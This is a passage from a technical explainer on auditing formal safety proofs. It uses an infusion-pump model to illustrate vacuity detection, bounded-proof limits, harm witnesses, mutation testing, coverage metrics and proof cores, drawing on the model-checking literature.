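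Some hazards have no corresponding variable in the world model. An air bubble in the line can kill a patient, but the pump model contains only the drug level L, and no condition on L means "air reaches the vein". Dalrymple and colleagues express the specification in terms of the world model, so the specification has the same gap. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), which develops bounds on the probability that an AI agent causes harm, requires only that harm be a yes-or-no event. But the probability of that event depends on the model's other variables, so if none of them carries any information about air in the line, the estimate can't reflect it. The free-action test produces no warning either, because there is no condition to search for. An auditor will notice the gap only when trying to translate "air in the line" into a condition on the model, so the list of hazards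 has to come from outside the model.

### Proofs that stop too early

Even with a correct model, a safety proof is vacuous if it covers too few steps for harm to occur. Many tools use bounded model checking, which checks whether a violation is reachable within k steps, as Simmonds, Davies and colleagues (2007) explain in *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC*. No pump policy can cause an overdose in four steps, so a four-step proof succeeds for every policy, and the correct model and the capped one are indistinguishable up to that point.

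A five-step proof rules out the pump that always gives 2, but not pumps that take longer to overdose the patient. A pump that alternates doses of 2 and 1 produces the levels 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, with the overdose at step 9. Five steps are enough for a policy that looks only at the level, because a run that returns to an earlier level repeats itself from then on. The alternating pump must also remember its last dose, which doubles the number of states to check. In any finite system, a reachable violation can be reached in fewer steps than there are combined states of policy and environment. For real systems, that number is usually far too large for the bound to be useful.

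Trying each action once isn't enough either. Jackson (2008), in *Increasing modelling confidence with unsat core*, describes an Alloy model with Join and Befriend events. Each event worked in simulation, but exposing the model's flaw took two Joins and a Befriend, more events than the check allowed.

Chip designers face this problem constantly, because proofs about a whole block of a chip rarely finish. Kim and colleagues argue that a bounded proof is as good as a full one if all the interesting behaviour occurs within the bound. To estimate the bound, they write covers for filling every buffer and visiting every state of every state machine, and count the cycles in the shortest run that satisfies each cover. They also record the depths of counterexamples found during the project. They concede that many of these steps are subjective. In one design, a block hands out tags to incoming requests,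 and the interesting cases arise only after 1,024 cycles, when the block starts to run out of tags. No formal tool could search that deep, so they replaced the block with a simpler one that allows more behaviour and reaches those cases in fewer cycles.

The first estimate of the bound a proof needs can be wrong. *The Importance of Complete Signoff Methodology for Formal Verification* reports a case study in which covers showed that the proofs needed larger bounds than those previously considered sufficient. According to *Bounded Proof Sign off with Formal Coverage*, if a cover needs more steps than the proof has reached, engineers have to simplify the design further or split the assertion into smaller ones. Assumptions can also be compatible within the bound and conflict later, as *Coverage Models for Formal Verification* points out, so a witness at step 5 is no evidence that the model still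 behaves properly at step 50.

ZipCPU (2019) discusses a design that fails only after more than 65,000 steps, while a bounded check of it covered about 3,000. The same post mentions a memory controller that spends its first 20,000 steps in reset, so a shorter proof would not cover its normal operation. Engineers can shorten such delays for verification or use induction. An inductive proof shows that the property holds for the first few steps, and that whenever it has held for a few steps in a row, it also holds at the next one. ZipCPU (2020) reports proving the whole ZipCPU processor for all time this way, with between 8 and 18 steps.

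Induction removes the limit on the horizon but fixes none of the other faults. The proof for the capped pump covers runs of any length, and it still accepts the bad policy. The depth of an inductive proof also doesn't indicate how far to search for a witness. In some designs, ZipCPU found that induction needed 4 cycles while a cover check needed hundreds.

### When harm really is impossible

A search can also find no harm because the harm cannot happen, as with the reservoir that holds only 4 units. Similarly, if a mechanical lock blocks any dose above 1 while the patient's level is 4 or higher, the modeller is right to leave out the dose of 2 at that level. The free-action test then flags a safe pump. The flag is still correct, because it means only that the software makes no difference. Chechik and colleagues hold that an environment guarantee always calls for a correction, because either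 the model or the property contains an error, or the property belongs to the environment and should be stated that way. For the pump, the claim should be that the lock prevents an overdose whatever software the pump runs.

Searching the model cannot distinguish a real lock from a mistaken assumption. The line "no dose of 2 at level 4" is true if a lock enforces it and false if it only records the hospital's protocol. The auditor can model the lock as a separate part and run the free-action test with and without it. The witness of five doses returns without the lock and disappears with it, which proves that the lock is sufficient to prevent the harm in the model. The auditor can then ask how the lock might fail, for example because its level sensor sticks at 3. A separate proof that the safe policy works without the lock adds a second layer of protection, as long as the policy does not read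 the same sensor.

Software locks are harder to classify as part of the policy or part of the world. Chechik and colleagues assume that every variable belongs to either the component or the environment, but acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear. If the pump's firmware silently cuts a dose of 2 to 1 at level 4, an auditor who counts the firmware as part of the world will keep it when removing the policy, find no witness, and perhaps conclude that the patient's body prevents the overdose. It is safer to treat as policy anything that a software update could change.

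### Routes to harm that the model leaves out

A harm witness shows that the model contains some route to harm, but not that it contains every real one. The correct pump model passes every check so far. It has a witness, a nurse would find it realistic, and the pump that always gives 2 fails. But the safe policy still overdoses a patient whose kidneys stop clearing the drug, a route to harm that the model does not contain. The proof is not vacuous, because the policy does block the route that the model contains.

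Partial gaps of this kind are hard to find. According to Alloy's page on over-constraint, subtle cases may hide examples that would have revealed a safety problem, and no tools support finding them. It also says most modellers spend more debugging time on over-constraint than on anything else.

An auditor can narrow the gap by asking for a witness for each cause of harm instead of one for each harm. A nurse might name four ways to overdose a patient: too large a dose, weak kidneys, an injection by somebody else, and a command that quickly fills the line with drug while the patient is still connected. The auditor can also exclude each witness after finding it and search again, to see how much the routes differ. In the pump model, every run that reaches level 5 gets there by a dose of 2 at level 4, so all the witnesses belong to the first cause. The other three causes need new variables or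 rules, and the auditor has to repeat the proof after adding them.

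## Checking that every part of the specification matters

Suppose the hospital adds a rule to the pump's specification that the next dose after a sensor fault must be zero. The modeller adds a "fault" variable to the model but forgets to write anything that sets it to true. The verifier accepts the rule, and would accept it even for a pump that doubles the dose after a fault. A search for a harm witness won't find this gap, because the model can still produce an overdose, so the auditor has to check the specification part by part.

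Vacuity detection tools automate this check. They take a requirement the verifier has already proved, drastically change one part of it, and run the proof again. If the changed requirement still holds, that part made no difference.

### From antecedent failure to a general definition

In symbols, the rule is AG (fault → AX (d = 0)), where each state now also records d, the dose the pump has just given. Since no state has a fault, the rule holds by antecedent failure. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) credits Beatty and Bryant with first describing this problem in 1994.

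An engineer can check for antecedent failure by hand, for example by checking whether EF fault holds. *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, by Armoni, Fix and colleagues, described such handwritten checks as the prevailing but unsystematic practice in industry. Somebody has to remember to write the checks, and they miss parts of the specification that have no effect on the result for other reasons. Suppose the rule is that after a fault, either the next dose is zero or an alarm sounds, and a modelling error leaves the alarm permanently on. Faults occur, so EF fault holds, but the rule passes whatever the next dose is.

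In 1997 Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh gave a definition that covers both cases. A subformula is any part of a formula that is itself a formula, such as "fault", "d = 0" or "AX (d = 0)". Below, M is the system the verifier examined, the world model together with the policy.

- A subformula ψ affects a formula φ in M if replacing ψ by some other formula changes whether φ is true in M.
- A formula φ is vacuous in M if φ is true in M and at least one of its subformulas does not affect it.

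In the pump without faults, the rule is vacuous because "d = 0" does not affect whether it is true, since "after a fault the next dose is 2" is also true. The dose is the part that has no effect, but the modeller's mistake concerned the fault, so the auditor still has to work out the cause.

### Why one replacement is enough

A tool can't try every replacement because there are infinitely many formulas. Kupferman and Vardi proved that one replacement is enough if the tool treats each occurrence of a subformula separately. The right replacement depends on the occurrence's polarity. An occurrence has positive polarity if it is under an even number of negations (including zero) and negative polarity otherwise. A → B means "not A, or B", so A is under an implicit negation. In the fault rule, "fault" is negative and "d = 0" is positive.

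The proof relies on the fact that negation is the only basic operator that reverses implications. If P implies Q, then "P and R" implies "Q and R", AX P implies AX Q, and AG P implies AG Q, but ¬Q implies ¬P. Strengthening a formula in a positive position, or weakening one in a negative position, therefore strengthens the whole formula. "False" is the strongest formula, since it implies everything, and "true" is the weakest. So replacing a positive occurrence of ψ with "false", or a negative one with "true", gives the strongest version of φ that any replacement can produce. The usual notation for this version is φ[ψ ← ⊥].

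One run of the verifier on this strongest version is enough to determine whether ψ affects φ. If M satisfies it, M satisfies every other version too, so ψ does not affect φ. If M does not satisfy it, this replacement has turned a true formula into a false one, so ψ affects φ.

For the fault rule, the tool makes two replacements:

- Replacing "d = 0" by "false" gives AG (fault → AX false). Every state in the pump model has a next state, so AX false never holds, and the formula reduces to AG ¬fault. This is true in the model without faults, so the tool reports that "d = 0" does not matter.
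- Replacing "fault" by "true" gives AG AX (d = 0), meaning that the pump never gives any drug. This is false, because the safe policy starts with a dose of 2. So "fault" does affect the rule.

### The algorithm and its cost

The full check works like this:

1. Verify φ in M.
2. For each of the smallest subformulas, count the negations above it and replace it by "false" or "true" accordingly.
3. Verify each changed formula in M.
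4. If a changed formula holds, report φ as vacuous and show the changed formula. If it fails, keep the counterexample.

Checking only the smallest subformulas is enough to tell whether every part matters. Changing something inside ψ is one way of changing ψ, so if ψ does not affect φ, nothing inside ψ does either. But the resulting reports can be hard to read. Armoni and colleagues describe a requirement from an Intel design that passed vacuously because a wrong assumption about the environment fixed one signal at false. Replacing a whole phrase of the requirement gave a formula that made the mistake obvious, while replacing a single signal deep inside the phrase gave one that was much harder to read. They recommend checking the largest parts first and not looking inside any part that does not matter, which at worst doubles the number of runs.

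A requirement with n smallest parts needs n extra model-checking runs. In CTL, the logic with AG, AX and EF, the time for one run grows in proportion to the length of the formula, so the total time grows with the square of the length. The original IBM method avoided this by accepting only a restricted class of formulas and replacing one chosen part in each, so it needed only one extra run.

Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, found a way to speed up the thorough check. A model checker for CTL computes the set of states that satisfy each part of a formula, starting from the smallest parts. Their program does this for φ and all its changed versions in one pass. By the polarity argument, the set for a changed version always lies inside the original set or always contains it, so the program can use one set to compute the other faster. In most of their experiments the thorough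 check took about as long as plain model checking, and occasionally less.

Checking can take longer on larger industrial designs. Armoni and colleagues report on seven processor requirements. Proving one of them took 611 seconds, and checking its four changed versions took 16,132 seconds. All four versions were false, so the team also tried a bounded model checker, which is good at finding counterexamples, and it refuted them all in 25 seconds. This suggests trying the bounded model checker first, but it can't confirm that a changed version holds. For four of the other requirements, it had not finished after eight hours.

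### Interesting witnesses

When a changed formula fails, its counterexample is useful in itself. Suppose the modeller repairs the pump model so that a fault can occur at any step after the first and the policy gives 0 after a fault. The fault rule then holds, but its changed version AG (fault → AX false) fails. The model checker returns a run in which the pump starts at level 0, gives 2 units and reaches level 1, where a fault occurs. The pump then gives 0, and the level falls to 0.

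The original rule holds on this run and was tested by it, because a fault occurred and the next dose was zero. Beer and colleagues called such a run an interesting witness. The auditor gets one for each part that matters, with no extra work. Their method produced these witnesses only for requirements about all runs. Gurfinkel and Chechik's *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?* later extended this to every CTL formula.

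An auditor can also show the witness to someone who knows no logic. A nurse who follows the run above might ask what happens next. If the fault signal lasts only one step, the pump goes back to giving 2 units, although nobody has repaired the sensor. The proof is correct, but the requirement is too weak because it covers only the next dose.

Beer and colleagues reported that 20% of formulas passed vacuously in first runs, and that examining the witnesses revealed problems in about 10% of the remaining formulas. Both figures come from one team's own projects, but the second is especially relevant to an auditor because those formulas had passed the automatic check.

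### What a thorough check found

Purandare and Somenzi ran their program on 588 formulas for 88 models, which ranged from toy examples such as tic-tac-toe to parts of processors. Of these formulas, 470 were true. The program made 2,880 changed versions, and 547 of them held, showing that 100 formulas in 35 models were vacuous. That is about 21% of the true formulas, which is close to the IBM figure, but the agreement may be a coincidence because these were not first runs of new designs. The IBM method covered 411 of the 588 formulas and found 34 vacuous ones in 8 models.

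They did not sort all 100 into real problems and harmless ones, but they describe three cases in detail. The check helped most clearly with a circuit that multiplies numbers with a fractional part. One requirement was that when a multiplication starts and both inputs are valid, the output is valid. A valid number here is one not too close to zero for the circuit's normal format. Of 24 replacements, 20 left the requirement true. On investigating, they found that nobody had specified one of the circuit's inputs and that an overflow could corrupt the highest bit of the exponent. They also found that the output is always valid, so the condition about the inputs is unnecessary. The IBM method reported no problem with this circuit.

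The second circuit keeps the smallest and largest numbers in a stream and computes their average. One requirement described what may follow a reset, when the stored minimum is the largest possible number and the stored maximum is 0. The program found that the highest bit of each stored number is enough to identify this state. The circuit had no bug, but the engineers could replace the requirement with a stronger one.

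In the third case the alarms were correct but useless. The model describes philosophers who share chopsticks, and the requirement is that two neighbours never hold the same one. The program stores each philosopher's state, which is one of four, as two bits, one per chopstick. It reported that some of the bits in the requirement were unnecessary, but removing them gives an equivalent requirement, so the change would not improve the verification.

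Armoni and colleagues found that vacuity checks at Intel helped mostly when engineers had simplified a design or added assumptions to make the proof feasible, and had removed something important in the process. An auditor can therefore start with the clauses that depend on the most heavily simplified parts of the world model.

### Why "never harm" always passes

The next argument is derived from the definitions above, not taken from any of these papers. It concerns the most important requirement in the pump's specification, that the level never reaches an overdose.

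We can write the requirement as AG ¬overdose, where "overdose" stands for L ≥ 5. Its only smallest part is "overdose", which is under one negation, so the tool replaces it with "true". The result, AG ¬true, is the same as AG false, which is false in every model that has a starting state because "false" does not hold there. The replacement changes the truth value, so "overdose" affects the requirement, and the requirement is not vacuous. Writing it as AG (L ≤ 4) gives the same result, because "L ≤ 4" is positive and the tool replaces it with "false".

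This argument doesn't depend on the cap. The bad policy in the capped model passes the vacuity check, as does any other policy in any model with a starting state where the requirement holds. The interesting witness doesn't help either, because the starting state alone is a counterexample to AG false, so the auditor gets a run of length zero with the patient at level 0. The check catches only the faulty model without any starting state, where even AG false holds.

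A better choice of replacements would not fix this, because the correct model and the capped one behave identically under the safe policy. Any method that uses only the formula and the system's reachable behaviour under that policy must therefore return the same answer for both. This includes every alternative definition of vacuity below that uses only this information.

The auditor can find the cap only by looking at behaviour that the policy prevents, as the free-action test does. The vacuity check is still useful for clauses with several parts, such as the fault rule, where one part can make the others irrelevant.

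### Alarms about sound proofs

The check can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose the correct pump model has a variable for whether the pump is connected to the patient, and the requirement is that there is never an overdose while the pump is connected, written AG ¬(overdose ∧ connected). The safe policy satisfies it. The tool replaces "connected" with "true" and gets AG ¬overdose, which also holds because the safe policy prevents all overdoses, so the tool reports the requirement as vacuous. The engineer has proved more than the hospital asked for, but the tool reports this in the same way as a missing fault.

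The same alarm appears for the same requirement in the capped model, so an auditor can't dismiss it just because it looks harmless. The auditor can judge an alarm by reading the changed formula as a claim about the real device. "The sensor never fails" is clearly false, so the fault rule needs attention. "The patient never has an overdose" is what the hospital hopes for, so the auditor can make it the official requirement, which then needs the free-action test like any other.

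Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, discuss a similar example from Chechik and colleagues. The requirement is that when a car approaches a traffic light, the light eventually turns green. Many lights turn green periodically whether or not a car is waiting, so for those lights the condition about the car makes no difference. One could drop the condition to get a stronger requirement, but engineers often apply a standard set of requirements to many systems, and in other systems the condition does matter. Ben-David and Kupferman warn that when many alarms are false, designers may ignore all of them. They add that some tools report only certain kinds of vacuity to keep their users' patience.

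Chechik and colleagues had earlier proposed filtering the alarms by reporting only requirements that the environment guarantees by itself. Ben-David and Kupferman object that real vacuity can have other causes. For example, if a bug in the pump's own software clears the fault signal before anything can read it, the fault rule is vacuous, but the environment did not cause it.

### Ranking the alarms

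Ben-David and Kupferman propose ranking the alarms instead by how likely each changed formula is to hold by chance. They imagine a random run in which every basic statement is true with probability 1/2 at each step, independently of the others. The less likely the changed formula is to hold on such a run, the more surprising it is that the real system satisfies it, and the higher the alarm ranks.

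The requirements are written in linear temporal logic, where G, F and X mean "at every step", "at some step from now on" and "at the next step". The standard example is G (request → F ready), which requires every request to eventually lead to a ready signal. A system that satisfies this vacuously may satisfy G ¬request, so that there are never any requests, or GF ready, so that the ready signal keeps returning whether or not there are requests. The probability that a random run has no requests is 0, while the probability that it has infinitely many ready signals is 1. The absence of requests therefore gets the highest rank and the recurring signal the lowest, which matches an engineer's intuition.

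Most safety requirements have the form G θ, and these cause a difficulty. Ben-David and Kupferman prove that the probability of such a formula is always 0 or 1, and for many requirements it is 0 both before and after the change. They suggest dropping the outer G, computing the probability of θ at a single step, and ranking the alarms by how far the change lowers it. The table applies this to the request rule and to the two pump rules:

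| Requirement | Changed version that holds | Probability of θ before | Probability of θ after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (request → F ready) | G ¬request | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| G (request → F ready) | GF ready | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G (fault → X (d = 0)) | G ¬fault | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| G ¬(overdose ∧ connected) | G ¬overdose | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The two pump alarms get the same rank, although one comes from a broken model and the other from a policy that works as intended. The method uses only the form of the requirement, and it assumes that an overdose and a sensor fault each have a probability of one half. It separates alarms well when the requirements involve "eventually", but not when they are simple safety rules like these.

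Computing the exact probability can be very slow for long formulas, so Ben-David and Kupferman also give a quick estimate, built up from the formula's smallest parts. A basic statement gets 1/2, a negation gets 1 minus the value of what it negates, and an "and" gets the product of its two sides. "Next" leaves the value unchanged, and "eventually" gives 1 unless the value is 0. The estimate ignores connections between the parts, so it gives "p or not p" a probability of 3/4 instead of 1, and therefore gives "always, p or not p" a probability of 0, although this is always true. Ben-David and Kupferman welcome this error because it puts a requirement that rules nothing out at the top of the list. Errors in the other direction can hide a real problem, but they consider these rare. They support the ranking with worked examples, not data on which alarms engineers acted on.

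### When a part occurs more than once

The polarity argument assumes that each part occurs only once, or always with the same polarity. Suppose the pump's alarm must stay on once it has started, written AG (alarm → AX alarm). "Alarm" occurs negatively on the left and positively on the right. Replacing both occurrences with "true", or both with "false", gives a formula that is always true. A tool that tried only these two replacements would find the requirement vacuous in every model that satisfies it, including one where the alarm works properly.

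Replacing one occurrence at a time avoids this, but it checks only whether each occurrence matters by itself. In a model where the alarm never starts, replacing the right-hand occurrence by "false" gives AG ¬alarm, which is true. The resulting vacuity warning is useful, since nothing has tested the requirement. In other cases, the occurrences need to change together. "If the alarm is on, then the alarm is on" is true whatever the alarm does, but neither occurrence is redundant by itself if the alarm is sometimes on and sometimes off. Armoni and colleagues therefore recommend replacing occurrences both separately and together.

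The check for trace vacuity replaces all occurrences of the part with the same new variable x and tests whether the formula holds for every possible behaviour of x. The name comes from letting x take any value at each point of a trace, or run. For the alarm rule, the changed formula is AG (x → AX x). It fails when x is true at one step and false at the next, so the alarm does affect the rule. The check is easy to run because the tool only has to add one unconstrained variable to the model and verify the changed formula in the usual way.

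Armoni and colleagues prefer trace vacuity to the IBM definition, which allows only replacements that can be written as formulas. They object that irrelevant details can change the IBM verdict. Consider the requirement "if the alarm is on now, it is on at the next step" in a model containing only an alarm that is permanently on. Every step looks the same, so any formula about the present and future is true at all steps or at none. The requirement therefore stays true whatever formula replaces "the alarm is on", which makes it vacuous under the IBM definition. Now add the drug level L to the model. If "L = 0" replaces "the alarm is on", the changed requirement fails when the level rises from 0, so the original is no longer vacuous, although nothing about the alarm has changed. Adding a "previous step" operator to the specification language can change the verdict in the same way. Under trace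 vacuity, the alarm matters in all these cases.

They also considered letting x vary from state to state instead of from step to step, so that it would have the same value whenever a run returned to a state. This version reports vacuity too easily, and deciding it becomes impractical as the model grows.

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* shows that trace vacuity has a similar weakness for formulas that compare several possible futures. For example, AG (AX p ∨ AX ¬p) requires that the next value of p is always determined. In a model with one state that leads only to itself, this holds whatever p is, because there is only one next state. Adding an exact copy of the state, so that each state can lead to either of the two, gives a model that satisfies the same temporal formulas. But the new variable that replaces p can now be true in one copy and false in the other, so the requirement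 fails after the replacement. Gurfinkel and Chechik solve this by requiring the changed formula to hold in every model that behaves identically to the original. Their check can take exponentially longer than ordinary model checking, but it reduces to ordinary model checking for formulas that only make claims about all runs, which include most safety requirements.

An auditor rarely has to choose between these definitions. Armoni and colleagues prove that if every occurrence of a part has the same polarity, all the definitions they compare agree, and replacing the part with "true" or "false" is enough to check it. The choice matters mainly for requirements such as the alarm rule.

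*An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking* (2004) treats vacuity as a defect in the model checker's proof that a requirement holds. It therefore examines only that proof, which avoids the extra runs. Its definition is narrower than the others, so it does not raise some of their alarms. The verdict presumably depends on which proof the checker finds, much as the unsatisfiable core for the pump with contradictory assumptions depended on which steps the solver considered.

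### Several idle parts at once

A list of idle parts can mislead an engineer who wants to delete them. Suppose the requirement is AG (L ≤ 4 ∨ alarm), meaning that at all times the level is at most 4 or the alarm is on. The pump uses the safe policy, and a modelling error leaves the alarm permanently on. Replacing "L ≤ 4" by "false" gives AG alarm, which is true. Replacing "alarm" by "false" gives AG (L ≤ 4), which is also true. The tool therefore reports both parts as unnecessary. But replacing both gives AG false, which fails, so the engineer can remove either part but not both.

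In *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?*, Gurfinkel and Chechik extend the check to groups of parts, to find which ones are irrelevant together and which only separately. Their method adds further truth values to "true" and "false". In the simplest version, the tool replaces a part with a value M, for "matters", and evaluates the formula. "False and M" is false, because the part cannot change the result, while "true and M" is M. If the whole formula evaluates to M, the part matters. If it evaluates to true or false, the part is irrelevant, and that value is also the truth value of the original formula.

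The same method shows when a requirement fails for an irrelevant reason. Suppose somebody writes "the level is at most 4 and the battery is at 900%". This requirement fails at the first step of every run, and the counterexample gives no information about overdoses. An engineer who knew that "L ≤ 4" had no effect on the result would look for a typo before changing the policy.

### Specifications that are empty in every model

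All these checks need a finished model and a successful proof. Some specifications have parts that have no effect whatever the model is, and an auditor can find these much earlier. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues call a specification inherently vacuous if replacing one of its parts with a variable that may take any value gives an equivalent specification. Their example requires that a system eventually issue a grant whenever it is busy, and also whenever it is not busy. The system is always either busy or not, so "busy" is irrelevant and the two rules together mean that there is always another grant to come.

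Fisman and colleagues prove that inherent vacuity can equivalently be defined as being vacuous in every model that satisfies the specification. This is not obvious, because a different part might be idle in each model. Suppose that no single part is idle in every such model. Then each part matters in at least one of them. Placing these models side by side, so that a run may start in any of them, gives a combined model that satisfies the specification. Every part matters in the combined model, so the specification is not vacuous there.

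To test a part, a solver looks for a run that satisfies the original specification but violates the version with x in place of the part. If there is no such run, the part is idle in every model. The test is no harder in principle than checking whether any run satisfies the specification. Fisman and colleagues consider it especially important when engineers write the specification first and generate the system from it automatically, because the system then inherits any mistake in the specification.

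The pump's specification fails this test because it contains both AG (L ≤ 4) and the recovery rule, AG (L ≥ 5 → AX (L ≤ 4)). Under any model and policy that satisfy the first rule, L never reaches 5, so the second rule holds vacuously.

The hospital has to change the specification, because correcting the world model alone won't solve the problem. The recovery rule matters only if the model lets something other than the pump, such as a nurse's injection, raise the level to 5. The hospital then has to limit the first rule to overdoses that the pump causes.

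## Checking that the proof fails when the system is made unsafe

A harm witness shows that the verifier would reject some policy, such as the pump that always gives 2. But that pump is grossly unsafe, and real mistakes can be as small as a threshold that is off by one. To find out whether the proof would catch such a mistake, an auditor can make one small change to the policy or the world model, rerun the proof and record whether it fails.

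Programmers check their test suites this way, by planting faults in a program and counting how many the tests catch. Each altered program is called a mutant, and the tests kill it if at least one of them fails on it. Otherwise the mutant survives. Vacuity detection similarly alters the specification by replacing one part of a formula. The checks in this section mostly keep the specification fixed and change the policy or the model.

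### Three mutants of the pump

Raising the threshold in the safe policy from 3 to 4 makes the pump also give 2 units at level 4. Lowering it to 2 makes the level settle at 3. The third mutant keeps the policy but removes the body's clearance from the model, so the next level is L + d.

| Mutant | Levels, correct model | Proof | Levels, capped at 4 | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | fails | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | passes |
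| Threshold 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | passes | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | passes |
| No clearance | 0, 2, 4, 5 | fails | 0, 2, 4, 4 | passes |

In the correct model, the proof fails for the two mutants that cause an overdose and passes for the one that doesn't, as it should. The failure without clearance also shows that the proof relies on the body clearing the drug, so the auditor has to check that patients do. In the capped model, all three mutants pass, and even one dangerous mutant that passes is enough to show that something is wrong.

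A change that only removes runs from a model, such as lowering the cap from 6 to 4, is not a useful test. A proof that something never happens will still succeed, because the remaining runs were already safe. An auditor should therefore make the model less safe, for example by weakening the clearance or letting the motor deliver more than the software commanded.

### Judging the survivors

The safe policy assigns one of three doses to each of seven levels. Replacing a single dose with either of the other two gives 14 mutants. In the correct model, the proof fails only for the mutant that gives 2 at level 4. It should still succeed for the other 13, because they don't cause an overdose. In the capped model, the proof doesn't fail for any of the mutants, including the unsafe one.

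Four of the 13 survivors change the dose at level 5 or 6, which the pump never reaches, so they behave exactly like the original. Programmers call these equivalent mutants, and no test or proof can distinguish them from the original. The other nine behave differently but pass because they keep the level at 4 or below. Six of these never reach level 3, so adding the treatment requirement EF (L ≥ 3) kills them.

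Equivalent mutants can still be worth examining. The pump that gives 2 at level 5 survives only because the patient never reaches level 5 in the model. If a nurse's injection could bring the patient to that level, as with the recovery rule, the mutant would be dangerous.

The auditor can't use the model under audit to decide whether a mutant is dangerous. A simulation of the threshold-4 pump in the capped model stays at 4, so the mutant looks harmless. The auditor has to rely on arithmetic on the real pump's behaviour, an independent simulator or a nurse, preferably before anyone runs the proof. If a dangerous mutant then passes, the auditor can look for the cause with the free-action search, and then check the specification and the verifier's settings.

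The verifier may also run out of time on a mutant. The auditor should count these timeouts separately from kills and survivals, because leaving them out can make a weak proof look strong.

### Coverage metrics

Coverage metrics express the results of this kind of testing as a percentage. Hoskote and colleagues proposed one for model checking in 1999. The engineer picks a signal to observe, and a state counts as covered if flipping that signal in that state makes the proved requirement fail. The metric is mainly useful for finding missing requirements. For example, if no requirement mentions the pump's alarm, flipping the alarm signal never makes a requirement fail, so the alarm's coverage is 0%.

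The coverage metric does not detect the cap because, like the vacuity check, it depends only on the states the safe policy reaches. Suppose the engineer observes the signal "overdose", which is false at all five levels the safe policy reaches. Flipping it to true at any of these levels makes "never an overdose" fail, so coverage is 100% in both the correct model and the capped one.

Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi adapted a wider range of coverage measures from simulation, where engineers check which parts of a design their tests exercise. In a proof, a part of the design is covered if changing it makes the proof fail. If the parts are the pump's doses at each level, the dose at level 4 is covered in the correct model, and no dose is covered in the capped one. So whether a coverage figure can reveal a vacuous proof depends on what the engineer changes to compute it.

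### Proof cores

Mutation changes a part of the system to see whether the proof needs it. A proof core is a minimal set of parts that suffices for the proof, so removing any one of them breaks it. Ghassabani and colleagues developed this idea for proofs by induction and called these sets inductive validity cores. The simplest way to find a core is to delete one part of the model, retry the proof, leave the part out if the proof still succeeds, and repeat until no more parts can be removed.

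For the safe policy in the correct model, three parts remain:

- The level starts at 0.
- The next level is L + d − 1.
- The pump gives 1 at every level above 3.

The proof does not need the cap at 6. It also does not need the rule that the pump gives 2 up to level 3, since no available dose can take the level from 3 past 4. The three lines in the core are worth checking, because a mistake in any of them could invalidate the proof. If the core contained neither the policy nor the rule for the next level, the proof would not depend on what the pump does.

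In the capped model, one core consists of only the start at 0 and the cap at 4. This core exposes the problem because it contains neither the policy nor the clearance. But the three parts listed above are also a core of the capped model, since the safe policy keeps the level at 4 or below even without the cap. The auditor's order of deletion determines which core they get. If they try to delete the cap first, they get the three-part core, which is reassuring because it includes the policy and the clearance.

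A core is therefore conclusive only if it omits the policy. Simmonds and colleagues describe the same limit for vacuity detection in bounded model checking. They prove that if a variable is absent from the solver's core, the requirement still holds when anything else replaces that variable in the requirement. But no method that examines a single proof can rule vacuity out, because another proof might not need the variable. In their example, one subsystem always satisfies p and an independent one always satisfies q, so the requirement "always p, or always q" can be proved using only p or using only q.

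A variable can be idle even if it appears in every core. In another of their examples, p and q are true at the start, and whenever p is true, q is true one step later. The requirement is that p or q holds after one step. It holds because of q, so the p in the requirement is idle. But in the model, q follows from the earlier p, so p appears in the only minimal core. Simmonds and colleagues detect these cases by checking, for each time step, whether the variable appears in both the model's part of the core and the requirement's part. Here p at the start appears only in the model's part, and p one step later appears only in the requirement's part, so p is idle.

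An auditor who wants certainty about the pump can run the free-action test by deleting the whole policy and trying the proof again.

### Mutating verified programs

Researchers have tried mutation on programs that already had complete proofs. In January 2022, Notional Finance found a flaw in a verified smart contract that would have let users spend the same money twice. Part of the contract's specification was vacuous, so the proof would have succeeded even for a faulty program, and people who read the specification had missed this. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) cite this case in *IronSpec* as a reason for their work.

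One tool keeps the program unchanged and creates altered versions of the specification, called mutants. Suppose a sorting program's specification says only that each number in the output is at most the next one. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The tool might make the specification stricter by changing "at most" to "less than". A program that sorts properly would now fail on a list with repeated numbers, but the program that returns an empty list would still pass. If a program meets a stricter mutant, the original specification requires less than the program does, and a person then has to decide whether the difference matters. The tool discards mutants that are no stricter than the original, since the program would meet them automatically, and mutants that are vacuous.

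Goldweber and colleagues tested 14 specifications, eight small ones with planted mistakes and six from real verified systems. They found ten bugs in the real systems, and the developers confirmed them. Most of the leads came from other checks, including small proofs about specific inputs and outputs, but the researchers credit mutation with the leads in two of the systems. One of those two was a verified file server whose specification allowed a server that always returns an error, much as the pump's original specification allows a pump that never gives the drug. Across all the tests, 61 mutants survived, and the researchers judged 13 of them to be false alarms.

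Eleven of those false alarms came from QBFT, a protocol that lets computers in a network agree on a shared record even if some of them are malicious. Some of the surviving mutants implied that the proof would still pass with no malicious computers at all, so the researchers examined the model of the attacker. The model stopped an attacker from forwarding certain signed approvals it had received. When the researchers removed this restriction, the proof failed, and they constructed a run in which the protocol broke its safety requirement. Two other errors had been cancelling out the restriction. Mutants counted as false alarms therefore helped reveal that the model ruled out real attacks.

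*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) takes the opposite approach for Dafny programs, mutating the program and keeping the specification. The tool makes 40 kinds of change, 30 adapted from mutation tools for other languages and 10 based on mistakes that programmers had fixed in public Dafny projects. It made 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. On average, a program's specification killed 82% of its mutants, not counting invalid programs and timeouts. The share for all mutants pooled together is only about 72%.

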